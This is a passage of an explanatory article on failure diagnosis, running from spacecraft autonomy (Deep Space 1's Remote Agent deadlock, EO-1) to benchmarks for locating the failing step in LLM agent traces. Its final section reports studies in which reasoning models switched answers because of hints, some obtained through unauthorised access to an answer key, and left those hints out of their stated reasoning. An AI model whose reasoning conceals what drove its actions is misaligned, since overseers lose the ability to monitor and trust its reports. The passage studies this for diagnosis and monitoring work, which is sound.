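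The EO-1 team avoided the risk by giving L2 no power to act. The first Livingstone did help with recovery in the 1999 Remote Agent experiment on the Deep Space 1 probe. If Remote Agent could not repair a failed plan, it stopped the current activities and put the spacecraft into a stable standby state while it prepared a new plan.

### Recent missions and learned detectors

Engineers have since used small satellites to test onboard diagnosis more cheaply. *Model-Based Fault Detection and Diagnosis for Spacecraft* applies it to SONATE, a nanosatellite, and tests five cases, including a double fault in the onboard computer and the voltage converter that supplies it. Stottler Henke's own account, *Dis-MAESTRO*, describes model-based software that diagnosed faults in the power system of a small satellite aboard the International Space Station. That experiment began in February 2022 and lasted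 18 months. Software of this kind can support its diagnosis by showing which reading differed from the expected value.

NASA's ASTRA is a more recent test. It runs on LizzieSat-1, a commercial satellite that went into orbit in March 2024, and has its own processor with 32 gigabytes of memory. Underwood, Figueroa and colleagues (2025) report in *ASTRA* that version 1.0 demonstrated communication and control, but its applications only monitored the satellite, so the flight did not show whether ASTRA could diagnose a fault.

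Diagnosis was planned for version 2.0, which would use a simplified simulation of the power system to predict the battery's charge. If the predicted charge fell too low, the software would switch off the least important equipment and record the action and the reason for the ground team to download. EO-1's team had no such record of L2's reasoning. A recorded reason such as "predicted charge below the limit" would explain why the software switched off a camera, but not why the battery was low. To find that out, the ground team would need the separate fault diagnosis that version 2.0 is meant to provide.

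Engineers can also train a detector on past telemetry, as they do in industrial plants. One common design is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a set of readings and then reconstructs them. A large reconstruction error, like a high Q value in a plant, means the readings depart from their normal pattern.

Suppose a heater's measured current is 2.0 amps, but the network reconstructs it as 0.4 amps while reproducing all the other readings closely. The detector can report that the heater current is unusual given the rest of the data. This narrows the search, but the heater, its switch or the current sensor could be at fault. The error may also be large because the team has started using the heater in a way the training data did not include. To choose among these explanations, an engineer needs to know how the parts are connected, and a model like L2's contains that information.

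## Deep Space 1: diagnosing a failed agent from Earth

The first version of Livingstone flew as part of Remote Agent, a program that twice took control of the experimental NASA probe Deep Space 1 in May 1999. On its second day in control, Remote Agent stopped carrying out its plan. Livingstone could diagnose a stuck valve or switch, but this fault was in Remote Agent's own code, and engineers had to find it from about 96 million kilometres away. At that distance, a radio signal takes almost 11 minutes to make the round trip.

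### Three programs and a slow link

Remote Agent had three main parts. The planner turned goals, such as photographing asteroids for navigation, into a schedule of tasks. The executive broke each task into commands and sent them to the probe's ordinary flight software. Livingstone diagnosed hardware faults and suggested repairs.

*Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, by Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, reports that the radio link carried about 1 kilobit per second up to the probe and 4 kilobits per second down. Remote Agent could use 32 megabytes of memory and up to 45% of a 20-megahertz processor. Its compressed program was 4.7 megabytes, so sending a full new copy at 1 kilobit per second would have taken more than 10 hours.

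Remote Agent's telemetry averaged 10 bits per second, or 0.25% of the downlink, according to the team's validation report, *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000). The agent used so little bandwidth because it sent a message only when something happened, such as when a task started, a component changed mode or two of the agent's parts exchanged a message. To describe the hardware's state, it sent only the independent variables in Livingstone's model, and a second copy of Livingstone on the ground calculated the rest.

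Both the ground team and the probe's ordinary fault protection could disable Remote Agent with a single command. Remote Agent reacted to faults at slightly lower thresholds than the fault protection did, so it had the first chance to fix them. If it took too long, the fault protection would shut it down and handle the fault.

### An unexpected search path

The flight team handed control to Remote Agent with a single command on 17 May, according to *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* (Rayman, 1999), kept by the mission's chief engineer. Over two days, Remote Agent was supposed to photograph asteroids, run the probe's ion engine for about 12 hours and respond to faults that the team simulated with false readings.

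The first surprise was that the planner on the probe, while working on its first plan, backtracked much more than it had in a ground test the day before, although the team believed the conditions were the same. Backtracking means undoing decisions that led to a dead end. The team could see it in PS Graph, a ground tool that plotted the search's progress against the number of steps taken. The plot is a diagonal line if every step makes progress, and it bends away from the diagonal when the planner backtracks. The team was worried because a planner that backtracks too much can run out of time, and earlier tests had shown that this would happen at about 0.5% of the possible start times.

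The planner produced a correct plan. The team later found that the file of asteroid goals on the probe differed from the one on the ground computer, so the planner had been solving a slightly different problem. Bernard and colleagues count this as evidence that it could cope with last-minute changes, but it also means that the team had rehearsed with the wrong file. Comparing fingerprints of the input files before the start would have exposed the difference, and even at 10 bits per second, a 256-bit fingerprint takes only 26 seconds to send.

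### The engine that stayed on

Remote Agent worked well for most of the first day. When a simulated fault left the camera's power switch stuck on, it made a new plan that allowed for the camera staying on. At about 7:00 a.m. on Tuesday, California time, the team noticed that it had not ordered the engine to stop thrusting. The probe was healthy, and most of Remote Agent seemed to be working. With the telemetry they already had, the engineers could quickly narrow down the explanations:

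| Possible explanation | What the telemetry showed |
|---|---|
| Remote Agent had crashed | It was still running and sending messages |
| It had abandoned the plan because of a fault | It had not reported abandoning the plan |
| It had failed to send one command | It had stopped executing the plan altogether |
| Plan execution had stalled | This fitted all the evidence |

To find out why the plan had stalled, the team sent low-level commands to the executive, which could accept them without going through the plan, and got more information back. According to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), which reproduces a NASA status report, the team left the software running while retrieving diagnostic data, then halted it at 4:10 p.m., about nine hours after noticing the problem.

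Waiting made sense because stopping Remote Agent would have erased the stalled program from memory, destroying evidence that nobody could recover. Meanwhile, the engine was doing little immediate harm. The project had limited thrusting to about 12 hours to keep the probe on course for an asteroid encounter in July. But an ion engine pushes very gently, and the probe could probably have corrected for a few extra hours of thrust in the two months that remained. The team therefore had much more time to correct the course than it needed to investigate. If the probe's condition had worsened, the team could still have disabled Remote Agent with one command.

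### How two threads deadlocked

By late afternoon the team had found the cause in the executive's code. Two of its threads, which are sequences of instructions that run at the same time, were each waiting for a signal from the other. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, reproduce the faulty code. Each event has a counter, which a thread checks before it goes to sleep so that it doesn't miss an event that has already happened. With invented counter values, the failure works like this:

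1. Thread A checks the counter for event 1. It still reads 5, so A's next instruction is to sleep until event 1 happens.
2. Before A executes that instruction, thread B signals event 1. The counter rises to 6, but the signal wakes only threads that are already asleep.
3. A goes to sleep, although event 1 has just happened.
4. B goes to sleep until A signals event 2. A can't do so while it is asleep, so neither thread ever wakes.

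The remedy is a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt. If the check and the instruction to sleep are in the same critical section, B cannot signal between them.

The deadlock requires B to signal in the brief gap between two instructions of A, so a program can run for years without deadlocking. *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999), a press release from JPL, the NASA laboratory that ran the mission, puts the number of ground runs at about 3,000, and the deadlock occurred in none of them. That record would normally suggest a failure rate of at most 0.1% per run, at 95% confidence. But this estimate applies only under test conditions, and thread timing depends on whatever else the computer is doing.

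The team had also focused its formal tests on the models of the spacecraft, and had tested the general-purpose programs that use these models, including the executive, mostly as a side effect. Bernard and colleagues conclude that those programs need thorough tests of their own and, where appropriate, formal methods, which check a program's logic mathematically.

In 1997, Havelund and colleagues analysed another part of the executive with a model checker, a formal-methods tool that tries every order in which the threads in a simplified model can run. It found five errors, one of which had the same pattern as the later deadlock. The team was evaluating the method rather than checking the whole executive, and the code that failed in flight did not exist yet.

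After the deadlock, researchers tested whether they could find it from the source code, without the telemetry. One group read the code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines. A second group modelled these lines, and by Sunday morning its model checker had found the deadlock. The test was not completely blind, because both groups knew that the fault involved communication between the planner and the executive, and they remembered the error from 1997. Still, the result suggests that a model checker could have caught the fault before the flight if someone had run it on that code. Engineers still needed the flight data to confirm that this error, and not another defect, had stopped the plan.

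### Why Livingstone did not find the fault

The validation report lists 57 components in Livingstone's model, including the ion engine, 12 switches with their sensors, and eight thrusters with their valves. The executive and its threads are not on the list. Livingstone could diagnose faults only in components in its model, which may be why it missed the deadlock, though Bernard and colleagues do not say so.

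Livingstone also found no contradiction. The last command had told the engine to thrust, and the engine was thrusting, so Livingstone's model correctly showed the probe as healthy. The problem was that the executive had not sent the next command, and Livingstone did not check whether the executive was following the plan.

According to the team's technical reports, people found the cause of the failure using telemetry and information they drew out of the executive. JPL's press release instead credits Remote Agent with diagnosing its own problems and quotes Nicola Muscettola, one of its developers, as saying that it provided "a list of possible reasons for the bug." The technical reports describe no such list.

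The press release's account of the simulated hardware faults is better supported. On the Friday, Livingstone correctly traced a fault to a sensor rather than the device it was measuring. When a thruster valve appeared to be stuck shut, Livingstone did not need to determine which of two valves had failed, because the same change of control mode would work around either fault.

### Flying again without the patch

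The team had met about 70% of its objectives before stopping Remote Agent. The team had only until the end of the week to meet the rest, because the project needed the following week to prepare for the asteroid encounter. Overnight, in about 10 hours, the team wrote a six-hour scenario for the remaining objectives and tested it together with a patch for the deadlock. The project's managers accepted the scenario but refused to send the patch because they thought it had not been tested enough.

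The managers chose to fly Remote Agent with a known fault, although a correction was available, because they knew what the deadlock did. Remote Agent stalled, but the probe stayed healthy and one command restored normal control. A mistake in the patch could have had effects that nobody had seen. Thorough testing was also slow, since the team could run only 10 tests in four weeks on one of its most realistic ground computers. Before the flight, a board that reviewed changes had rejected 6 of the last 10 requests, and it often preferred to plan around a known fault rather than fly code that had not been fully retested.

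The team also considered another deadlock within six hours very unlikely, based on its experience on the ground. That was weak evidence, because the flight had just contradicted it. Remote Agent had stalled once in about 20 hours of flight. If that rate were constant, the chance of another stall within six hours would be about 26%. A rate based on one event is very uncertain, but it is better evidence of the risk than thousands of successful runs under different conditions. The decision was sensible mainly because another stall would have done little harm. The team had also tested a contingency procedure that would let it meet most of its objectives even if the deadlock happened again.

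### A lost message

The deadlock did not recur on Friday 21 May, but a second anomaly occurred when Remote Agent started the engine. A message about the engine's state was lost somewhere between the flight software and Remote Agent. Without that confirmation, Remote Agent stopped the startup sequence, which Nayak and colleagues consider the correct response. Its record of the engine's state no longer matched the engine's actual state.

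The engineers could tell immediately from the telemetry that either the flight software had not sent the message or Remote Agent had not received it. They could not narrow down the cause any further, and it was still unknown when Bernard and colleagues presented their report nine months later.

The mismatch was harmless, and Remote Agent completed its remaining objectives. Such a mismatch could have been more serious in other circumstances. For example, the planner had a rule against taking pictures while the engine was thrusting, and Remote Agent might have broken that rule if it had wrongly recorded the engine as off.

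The team already knew that a lost message could cause such an error. Bernard and colleagues explain that the flight software could have prevented the error by periodically resending the current values, but the team had considered this outside the experiment's scope. If the software had resent the engine's state every minute, Remote Agent could have corrected its record within about a minute. The false alarms on EO-1 had a similar cause.

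### Telemetry and ground tools

The same weakness affected the team's view of the probe. Many telemetry messages made sense only together with earlier ones, so one missing packet could make later messages misleading. A ground tool called ExecView used these messages to show which tasks were waiting, running, finished or overdue. Its developers had built it for debugging on the ground and had not allowed for lost packets, so it sometimes showed the wrong status during the flight. A simpler tool, PacketView, listed each message on one line and marked any gap in the packet numbers, so engineers could at least see that something was missing.

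The team finished most of its ground tools late, and Bernard and colleagues found that only those that displayed data in the most obvious way were very useful. PS Graph was one of these, but only because the team had a ground run to compare with the flight. The team kept a copy of the planner on the ground, connected to a computer that ran the probe's flight software. This let engineers predict what the planner would do and notice when it did something else.

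Bernard and colleagues recommend designing the telemetry early and using it as the main or even the only way to debug the system during testing. Engineers who can also connect a debugger or read the memory directly may not notice that the telemetry lacks something they will need in flight. If they have to diagnose every test failure from 10 bits per second of telemetry, they will find such gaps while there is still time to fill them. The same recommendation applies to the commands for querying a running agent. The team should practise using them on a stalled agent, because a command that depends on the stalled part will not return a response.

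## Finding the failing step in an LLM agent's trace

The Deep Space 1 engineers had to diagnose a failure from very little telemetry. An engineer investigating an LLM agent usually has too much data, since a single trace can be as long as a novel. She can read the trace herself or give it to another language model. Since 2025, researchers have tested how often such a model finds the step that went wrong. Accuracy is improving but is still too low to rely on without checking.

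### Reading a trace

Suppose the customer asks for a refund for the cracked kettle 20 days after it arrived. The retailer's policy allows 30 days, but the agent refuses. Shortened to one line per span, with invented figures, the trace might look like this:

| Line | Span | Status | Duration (ms) | Output (characters) | Calls | Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tool: get orders | OK | 140 | 2,800 | 1 | Kettle, $40, delivered 20 days ago |
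| 2 | Tool: get policy | Error | 15,000 | 0 | 3 | Timed out |
| 3 | Model call | OK | 1,200 | 90 | 1 | "I will search the help pages" |
| 4 | Tool: search help pages | OK | 300 | 3,100 | 1 | "Returns (2019): within 14 days" |
| 5 | Model call | OK | 2,100 | 210 | 1 | "The 14-day limit has passed" |
| 6 | Tool: send message | OK | 90 | 40 | 1 | Refund refused |

To produce this table, the engineer normalises the trace, converting it into an ordered list of steps that all have the same fields. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) pair each tool call with its result and insert a sub-agent's actions at the point where they happened. Each step should keep its original identifier so the engineer can look up the full text later.

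She then reduces each span to one line. Replacing identical calls with a count can shorten a trace considerably. In one run that Zhang, Li and colleagues recorded, a framework checked its event queue 1,591 times, which would take up one line instead of 1,591.

Error codes, long durations and repeated calls are worth checking before she reads any text. Line 2 has all three, but they don't prove that this step caused the failure, because an agent can recover from a problem. Wang, Feng and colleagues found mistakes in 36.9% of the runs that succeeded.

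The engineer next compares the trace with a good run of the same task. In a good run, the policy lookup takes 90 milliseconds and returns 3,600 characters, and the agent never searches the help pages. A single good run can be misleading, because an LLM agent may take a different route each time even when nothing is wrong. *TrajAudit* (2026) tests a method called FAMAS that compares at least three runs of a task, including successful ones where they exist. If the retailer has no good run of this request, it can make one with a scripted test.

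Finally, she works backwards from the visible failure to the earliest step that accounts for it. In *CodeTracer*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2026) used this method to label failed coding runs. They started from the failing test, found the step that produced the error and asked which earlier decision had led to it. They stopped when the preceding steps contained no error, or when the cause had nothing to do with the agent's earlier decisions.

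In the kettle run, the refusal was based on the 14-day limit on line 5, which came from the old page on line 4. The agent looked for that page only because the policy lookup timed out on line 2. Nothing on line 1 explains the timeout, so line 2 is the earliest step that accounts for the refusal, though it is not the only one worth correcting.

### Environment faults and reasoning errors

The timeout is a fault in the agent's environment, which includes the tools, networks and services it depends on. In line 5, the model made a reasoning error by treating a page dated 2019 as current policy. Engineers can fix the policy service, but to prevent the reasoning error they would have to change the agent's instructions or its model, for example so that the agent hands over to a person when it can't read the policy.

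To tell whether a step caused an error or inherited it, the engineer checks what the model received at that step. If the input was correct and complete but the output was wrong, the model made a reasoning error. If the input was already wrong or incomplete, she has to look further back. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that had to count the films shared by two rankings. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and the answer given at step 19 was five instead of six. The table contained the film left out of the count, *Demon Slayer*, in tenth place, so the error was in step 16. If the table had not contained the film, the engineer would have had to investigate step 12 or the website.

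The model can also choose wrongly because of something outside it, as in the $400 refund, where the harness had removed the customer's email.

In published collections of failures, most causes are reasoning errors or unclear requests. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) classifies 170 failed runs, and its percentages imply that only 8 were system failures, such as an unreachable service. Six of those 8 came from the 42 failed runs of Flash, an agent that investigates incidents in live cloud services. The other 128 runs came from research test sets, where tools may break less often than in production.

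### AgentChaosBench

Zhang, Li and colleagues built AgentChaosBench, published in August 2026, to study environment faults. They used five applications, each with three to five agents. The applications' tasks are answering questions from a database, writing books, writing social media posts, building web pages and assessing job candidates. All the agents ran on Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters.

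The experimenters placed interceptors between the agents and their tools, model and guardrails, and between the agents themselves, to cause faults without changing the agents' code. They ran five inputs through each of five applications under eleven conditions, ten with a fault and one without, producing 275 traces. A program compared each faulty trace with the clean run of the same input to check that the fault had left its expected sign. Before testing any detectors, the experimenters removed everything that would reveal the answer.

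The detectors were five general-purpose language models working zero-shot, with no examples and no training for the task. Each read a compact trace and ranked the most likely of the eleven conditions. DeepSeek-v4-pro, the best of them, ranked the right fault first in 24.8% of the 250 faulty traces, compared with about 9% for random guessing. The other four, all smaller Qwen models, scored between 13.6% and 19.2%. DeepSeek-v4-pro named the right component in 31% of the 225 traces with a labelled location, and both the right fault and the right component in 22%.

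The next table shows how often the right fault was among a model's top three guesses, out of 25 traces for each fault.

| Fault | What the experimenters did | DeepSeek-v4-pro | Best of the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool failure | Returned an error instead of a result | 24 | 25 |
| Agent timeout | Made a request to another agent time out | 23 | 23 |
| Slow tool | Delayed a tool's reply by about 15 seconds | 11 | 11 |
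| Slow agent | Delayed an agent's reply by about 15 seconds | 7 | 13 |
| Loop | Forced an agent to repeat the same tool call | 2 | 12 |
| Wrong tool | Redirected a call to a different tool | 3 | 5 |
| Wrong agent | Sent a task to a different agent | 10 | 10 |
| Context overflow | Added an oversized response to the model's context | 0 | 8 |
| Corrupted output | Altered the content of a tool's reply | 4 | 5 |
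| Guardrail bypass | Let through a request that the guardrail should block | 1 | 1 |

The models nearly always recognised a tool failure, because the span has an error status. Other visible signs helped much less. Every loop trace contained at least three identical calls, and the compact view showed the count, but DeepSeek-v4-pro reported a loop in only 2 of 25. A rule that flags any call repeated three times would have caught all 25, though it might also have flagged harmless retries. The score of 8 for context overflow is misleading, because the smallest model got it by reporting that fault in many unrelated traces.

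#### Why a false "pass" looks like a true one

A working guardrail reads a request, applies a policy and records either "pass" or "block". The experimenters overrode the verdict, so the span recorded "pass" for a request that the guardrail should have blocked. A correct approval leaves the same verdict and status in the trace. A detector would have to know the policy and judge the request again to notice the difference. The models usually reported that nothing was wrong.

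Giving them a clean run for comparison did not help. Zhang, Li and colleagues explain that the input was harmless, so the guardrail passed it in the clean run too. This explanation is hard to reconcile with their own check, which required the bypassed request to break the policy. A working guardrail should have blocked such a request in the clean run, so the two traces would differ.

If the retailer records the amount, the approver and the policy version with each verdict, a second program can reapply the rule and catch errors, such as a "pass" for a $1,400 refund with no approver.

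#### What a clean run and a compact trace add

Clean runs helped most with faults that change a measurable value. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, a clean run raised recognition of context overflow by 55 percentage points and of slow tools by 35. An output size or duration is hard to interpret without a normal value for comparison. Some models got better at noticing a wrong tool or agent. Recognition of corrupted output fell by 5 to 15 points, because the altered text could be as plausible as the original.

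Analysing all 275 compact traces with DeepSeek-v4-pro cost $1.91. Analysing the raw traces cost $16.45, because they contained about 14 times as many input tokens. The model ranked the right fault first in 24.8% of the compact traces and 21.6% of the raw ones, and ranked it in the top three in 34.0% of the compact traces and 36.0% of the raw ones. These differences in accuracy are probably noise. When the researchers repeated a run, 48% of the model's first choices changed, although its overall accuracy hardly changed.

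The compact traces probably lose little because they keep the status, duration, output size and number of calls, where the more recognisable faults show up. At these prices and with traces of similar size, the retailer could check 10,000 runs a day for about $69 instead of $598. An engineer would still need the full text of any suspicious span.

#### Limits of the test

The low scores come from general-purpose models used without preparation, and better methods may well exist. The researchers did not test specialised detectors or a rule-based program, though a few simple rules could probably find the loops and slow tools. Agents running on a stronger model might also respond to faults differently, for example by questioning a corrupted result. Each trace contained only one planted fault, and each application had only five inputs.

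The test is also too small to establish a false alarm rate. DeepSeek-v4-pro reported a fault in 3 of the 25 clean traces. If that 12% rate held in production, where failures are rare, nearly all its alarms would be false.

### Benchmarks of reasoning errors

Who&When, an early benchmark for reasoning errors, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had three experts identify the agent and the step responsible for each failure, which took about 84 hours in total. They then tested three ways of using a language model to do this. The model read the whole trace at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly halved the trace, keeping the half it judged to contain the mistake.

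With GPT-4o, reading the whole trace was the most accurate way to find the responsible agent (53.5%), and reading step by step was the most accurate way to find the failing step (14.2%). Reading the whole trace identified the right step in only 8.7% of cases on average, which is worse than random guessing. All three methods had close to 0% accuracy on the longest traces, which had 93 to 130 steps.

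*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a prediction can identify the right agent but the wrong step, which is partly why agent accuracy is higher than step accuracy. If one agent took 20 of a run's 33 steps, an engineer who knows that agent failed still has 20 steps to read. In a single-agent system like the retailer's, identifying the agent doesn't narrow the search.

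Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark every error in 148 traces for their benchmark, *TRAIL*. The annotators marked 841 errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, scored only 11% at identifying both the location and the type of the errors.

#### Results from 2026

Scores on Who&When have since risen considerably. DeFA, Deng and colleagues' program, first works out which steps used the results of earlier ones. It then marks suspicious steps, follows their causes and effects along these links, and has a language model choose among the candidates. With GLM-5.2 as its language model, DeFA found the exact step in 52.7% of the traces and the right agent in 72.3%. GLM-5.2 found the step in only 17.9% when it read the whole trace without DeFA, so the method accounts for much of the improvement.

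DeFA found the exact step in 80.3% of 300 traces from a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark contains only runs that had succeeded but failed once an error was injected. The correct answer is therefore much more certain, but injected errors seem easier to find. On these traces, GLM-5.2 found 69.7% of the errors by simply reading the whole trace.

AgentRx, built by Barke and colleagues, gives the diagnosing model evidence that a program can check. It writes rules based on the tool descriptions, any written policy and the trace itself, then lists the steps that break them. In one run, a shop's agent told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, and a rule checked that number by counting the options in the tool's reply. In failed runs from a simulated online shop, the rules raised the share of failing steps identified correctly from 29.9% to 42.7%.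 A cheaper version that writes all its rules at once costs $0.18 per trace, compared with $0.05 for the diagnosing model alone.

Rules can also mislead the diagnosis. In one Flash run, the underlying problem was a server fault, but most of the rule violations concerned how the agent had made its query, so they pointed to the wrong type of failure.

CodeTraceBench (Li and colleagues) contains runs of coding agents, and TELBench (Wang, Feng and colleagues) contains runs of agents researching a question on the web. Detectors have to find all the faulty steps, so both benchmarks use the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most of the faulty steps and flags few others.

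| Benchmark | Runs | What the detector has to find | Best result in the work cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184 | One step chosen by experts | 52.7% exact |
| Who&When Pro | 300 of 12,326 | An injected error | 80.3% exact |
| TRAIL | 148 | Every error and its type | 11% |
| AgentRx | 170 | The first failure the agent does not recover from | 36% to 83%, depending on the kind of run |
| CodeTraceBench | About 3,300 | The faulty steps | F1 of 48.0% |
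| TELBench | 1,000 | The faulty steps, and the first of them | F1 of 54.9%; first error in 24.1% |

The percentages come from different tasks, so they don't show which detector is best. The highest AgentRx figure comes from Flash, whose runs are typically only three steps long. On TELBench, a detector can often recognise parts of a faulty run without finding the first error. On the 400 harder runs, the best detector identified the first error in only 12%.

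### Classifying failures with MAST

An operator also needs to know whether the same kind of failure keeps happening. The Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) gives failures standard names so that an operator can count them. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed it from 150 traces. It has 14 types of failure in three groups:

| Group | Types of failure |
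|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task; disobeying the assigned role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning |
| Verification | Stopping too early; checking too little or not at all; checking incorrectly |

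An annotator labels the whole run and can give it several labels. The run with the wrong refund would count as lost conversation history, because the harness dropped the customer's email. If a second agent had checked and approved the $400 payment, the run would also count as incorrect checking.

The annotators' agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures how far agreement exceeds what chance would produce:

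κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For example, if two people agree on 94% of labels and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.94 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.88. The MAST annotators had refined the definitions together, so people who have only the written definitions may agree less often. The annotators' agreement was also on the type of failure, not the step where it occurred.

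MAST covers environment faults poorly. Barke and colleagues ran AgentRx on 1,022 MAST traces, and 7.6% received a label with no counterpart in MAST. The AgentRx labels that MAST lacks include those for system failures and invalid tool calls.

### Is there one decisive step?

Zhang, Yin and colleagues call an action a decisive error if replacing it with a correct one would turn the failure into a success. If several actions qualify, the earliest counts. Choosing a single action gives an engineer one place to start and makes detectors easy to score. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), a later benchmark, also accepts only one agent and step per trace as the correct answer, though it gives some credit for near misses. But the Who&When annotators had to judge from the logs what a correction would have changed. Before they discussed their labels, each was unsure about 15% to 30% of them.

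The Who&When definition of the failing step assumes that every action after the correction is right, which favours early mistakes. Barke and colleagues instead look for the first failure from which the agent does not recover. The two definitions lead to different steps in at least one run. There, the Who&When label marks a problem that the system got around by switching from its web-browsing agent to its file-reading agent. Barke and colleagues place the critical failure later, when the system invented a file or path.

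In the kettle run, the agent would have paid the refund if the policy lookup had worked, and probably also if it had asked a person instead of relying on a page from 2019. Now suppose the agent had also misread the delivery date as 40 days ago, when it was 20. With only the policy corrected, it would still refuse because 40 days exceeds the 30-day limit, and with only the date corrected, it would refuse because 20 days exceeds the outdated 14-day limit. Neither mistake is therefore decisive unless everything after the correction goes right.

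*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have several reasonable explanations. Three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to each of 289 failures. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. For example, one expert may expect an agent to start with a web search, while another thinks it reasonable to start by writing code.

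The researchers ranked the steps by how many experts had marked them, then scored language models on how well they reproduced the ranking, where 1 is a perfect score. On hand-built systems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44, compared with 0.13 for random guessing. The researchers conclude that earlier benchmarks made models seem worse at this task than they are.

Their conclusion is too strong, since 0.44 leaves room for improvement. The experts also had no shared rule for choosing among faulty steps, so they could disagree about minor ones and still agree on the main one. Agreement is higher when annotators follow a common procedure, as in Li and colleagues' coding runs, where kappa for the critical step was 0.73. But annotators can also agree because the rule specifies in advance which of two real causes to count.

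Scoring against a single label can make a detector seem worse than it is. When GLM-5.2 read whole Who&When traces, it found the exact step in only 17.9%, but its answer was within three steps in 68.5%. An engineer who starts reading that close to the error may well find it. (In a ten-step run, this tolerance can cover seven of the steps, so the second figure flatters the model.)

A method can also find the failing step but misdiagnose the error. On Who&When Pro, DeFA found the step in 80.3% of traces but identified the right type of error in only 41.0%. It therefore found the right step but got the type of error wrong in at least 39% of traces, where an engineer who relied on its explanation might have repaired the wrong thing.

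A single label also leaves out other faults that need repair. A detector that reported only the timeout in the kettle run could get full marks. If the retailer repaired only the policy service, the agent might use the 2019 page again the next time the service failed.

The retailer should therefore ask for a ranked list of steps with the evidence for each, preferably from several models. A study by In and colleagues found that combining two OpenAI models with Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the score on hand-built systems to 0.50. For the kettle run, such a list could lead the retailer to repair the policy service, delete the old page and instruct the agent to ask a person when it can't read the policy. The retailer could then replay the run with each change separately to see which are enough to prevent the refusal.

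## Establishing why the agent acted

After an engineer finds the step where a run went wrong, she still has to establish why the agent acted as it did. For the $400 refund, she can read what the model wrote before it called the payment tool, ask the agent about the payment afterwards, or rerun the step with part of its input changed. Reading and asking give her the model's own account, which may be false. Rerunning the step is an experiment, and researchers use the same method to check such accounts.

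### What the model wrote before it acted

Stated reasoning, also called a chain of thought, is the text a language model produces before or alongside an action. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often this text mentions something that changed the model's answer. They asked multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular option. The hint might be someone's opinion, an answer in the question's metadata, or information from unauthorised access to the answer key. Whenever a model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint.

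*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so a long account is not necessarily complete. When Chen and colleagues trained models in a way that increased hint use, the models mentioned using the hints less than 2% of the time.

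Young ran a similar test on 12 newer or openly available models with 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They acknowledged a hint from unauthorised access 79.4% of the time, but a hint about their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5% of the time. The lower figure is a concern for agents because they constantly read their own earlier conclusions.

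Faithfulness rates also depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, almost double its earlier result. Young suggests several possible reasons, including more explicit hints, a change in the hosted model, and different judging criteria. For hints from a supposed expert, a method that began with a keyword search found an acknowledgment in 97.3% of cases, while a language model that judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint found one in 53.9%. An operator therefore can't look up a single faithfulness rate for its model.

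These tests put the hint in the question, whereas an agent gets much of its information from tools. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) compares the two routes. In one scenario, a county board has to vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and the model also receives text that reveals the user's politics. The same text appears either in the user's message or in a tool result. It is either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model has to infer them.

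All 15 openly available models in the study were less likely to record a decision to tailor the answer when the material came from a tool. They were also less likely to record it when they had to infer the preference. Among answers that followed the user's preference, the gap between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. (OLMo seldom followed preferences that came from a tool, so its large gap affected few answers.)

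Telling models to name the source of every relevant fact narrowed the gap in unrecorded tailoring for seven models and widened it for four. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models recorded less about the user's message. The retailer therefore can't assume that a similar instruction would make its agent's reasoning more complete.

The refund agent reads orders, policies and customer notes through tools, so the experiment's tool results are the more relevant ones. But it measured opinions rather than payments, and the experimenters wrote the tool call themselves instead of letting the model choose it.

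### Useful text and faithful text

Reasoning text is useful for monitoring if it helps someone recognise a bad run, and faithful if it correctly describes what produced the action. Suppose the agent writes "the coffee machine arrived damaged" just before it pays $400. A program that compares this sentence with the customer's email can stop the payment if the two disagree, even if the sentence had no influence on the model's choice. A faithful account can also be useless for monitoring. If the order database had swapped the two product names, the agent could describe its reasoning accurately and nothing in the text would look wrong.

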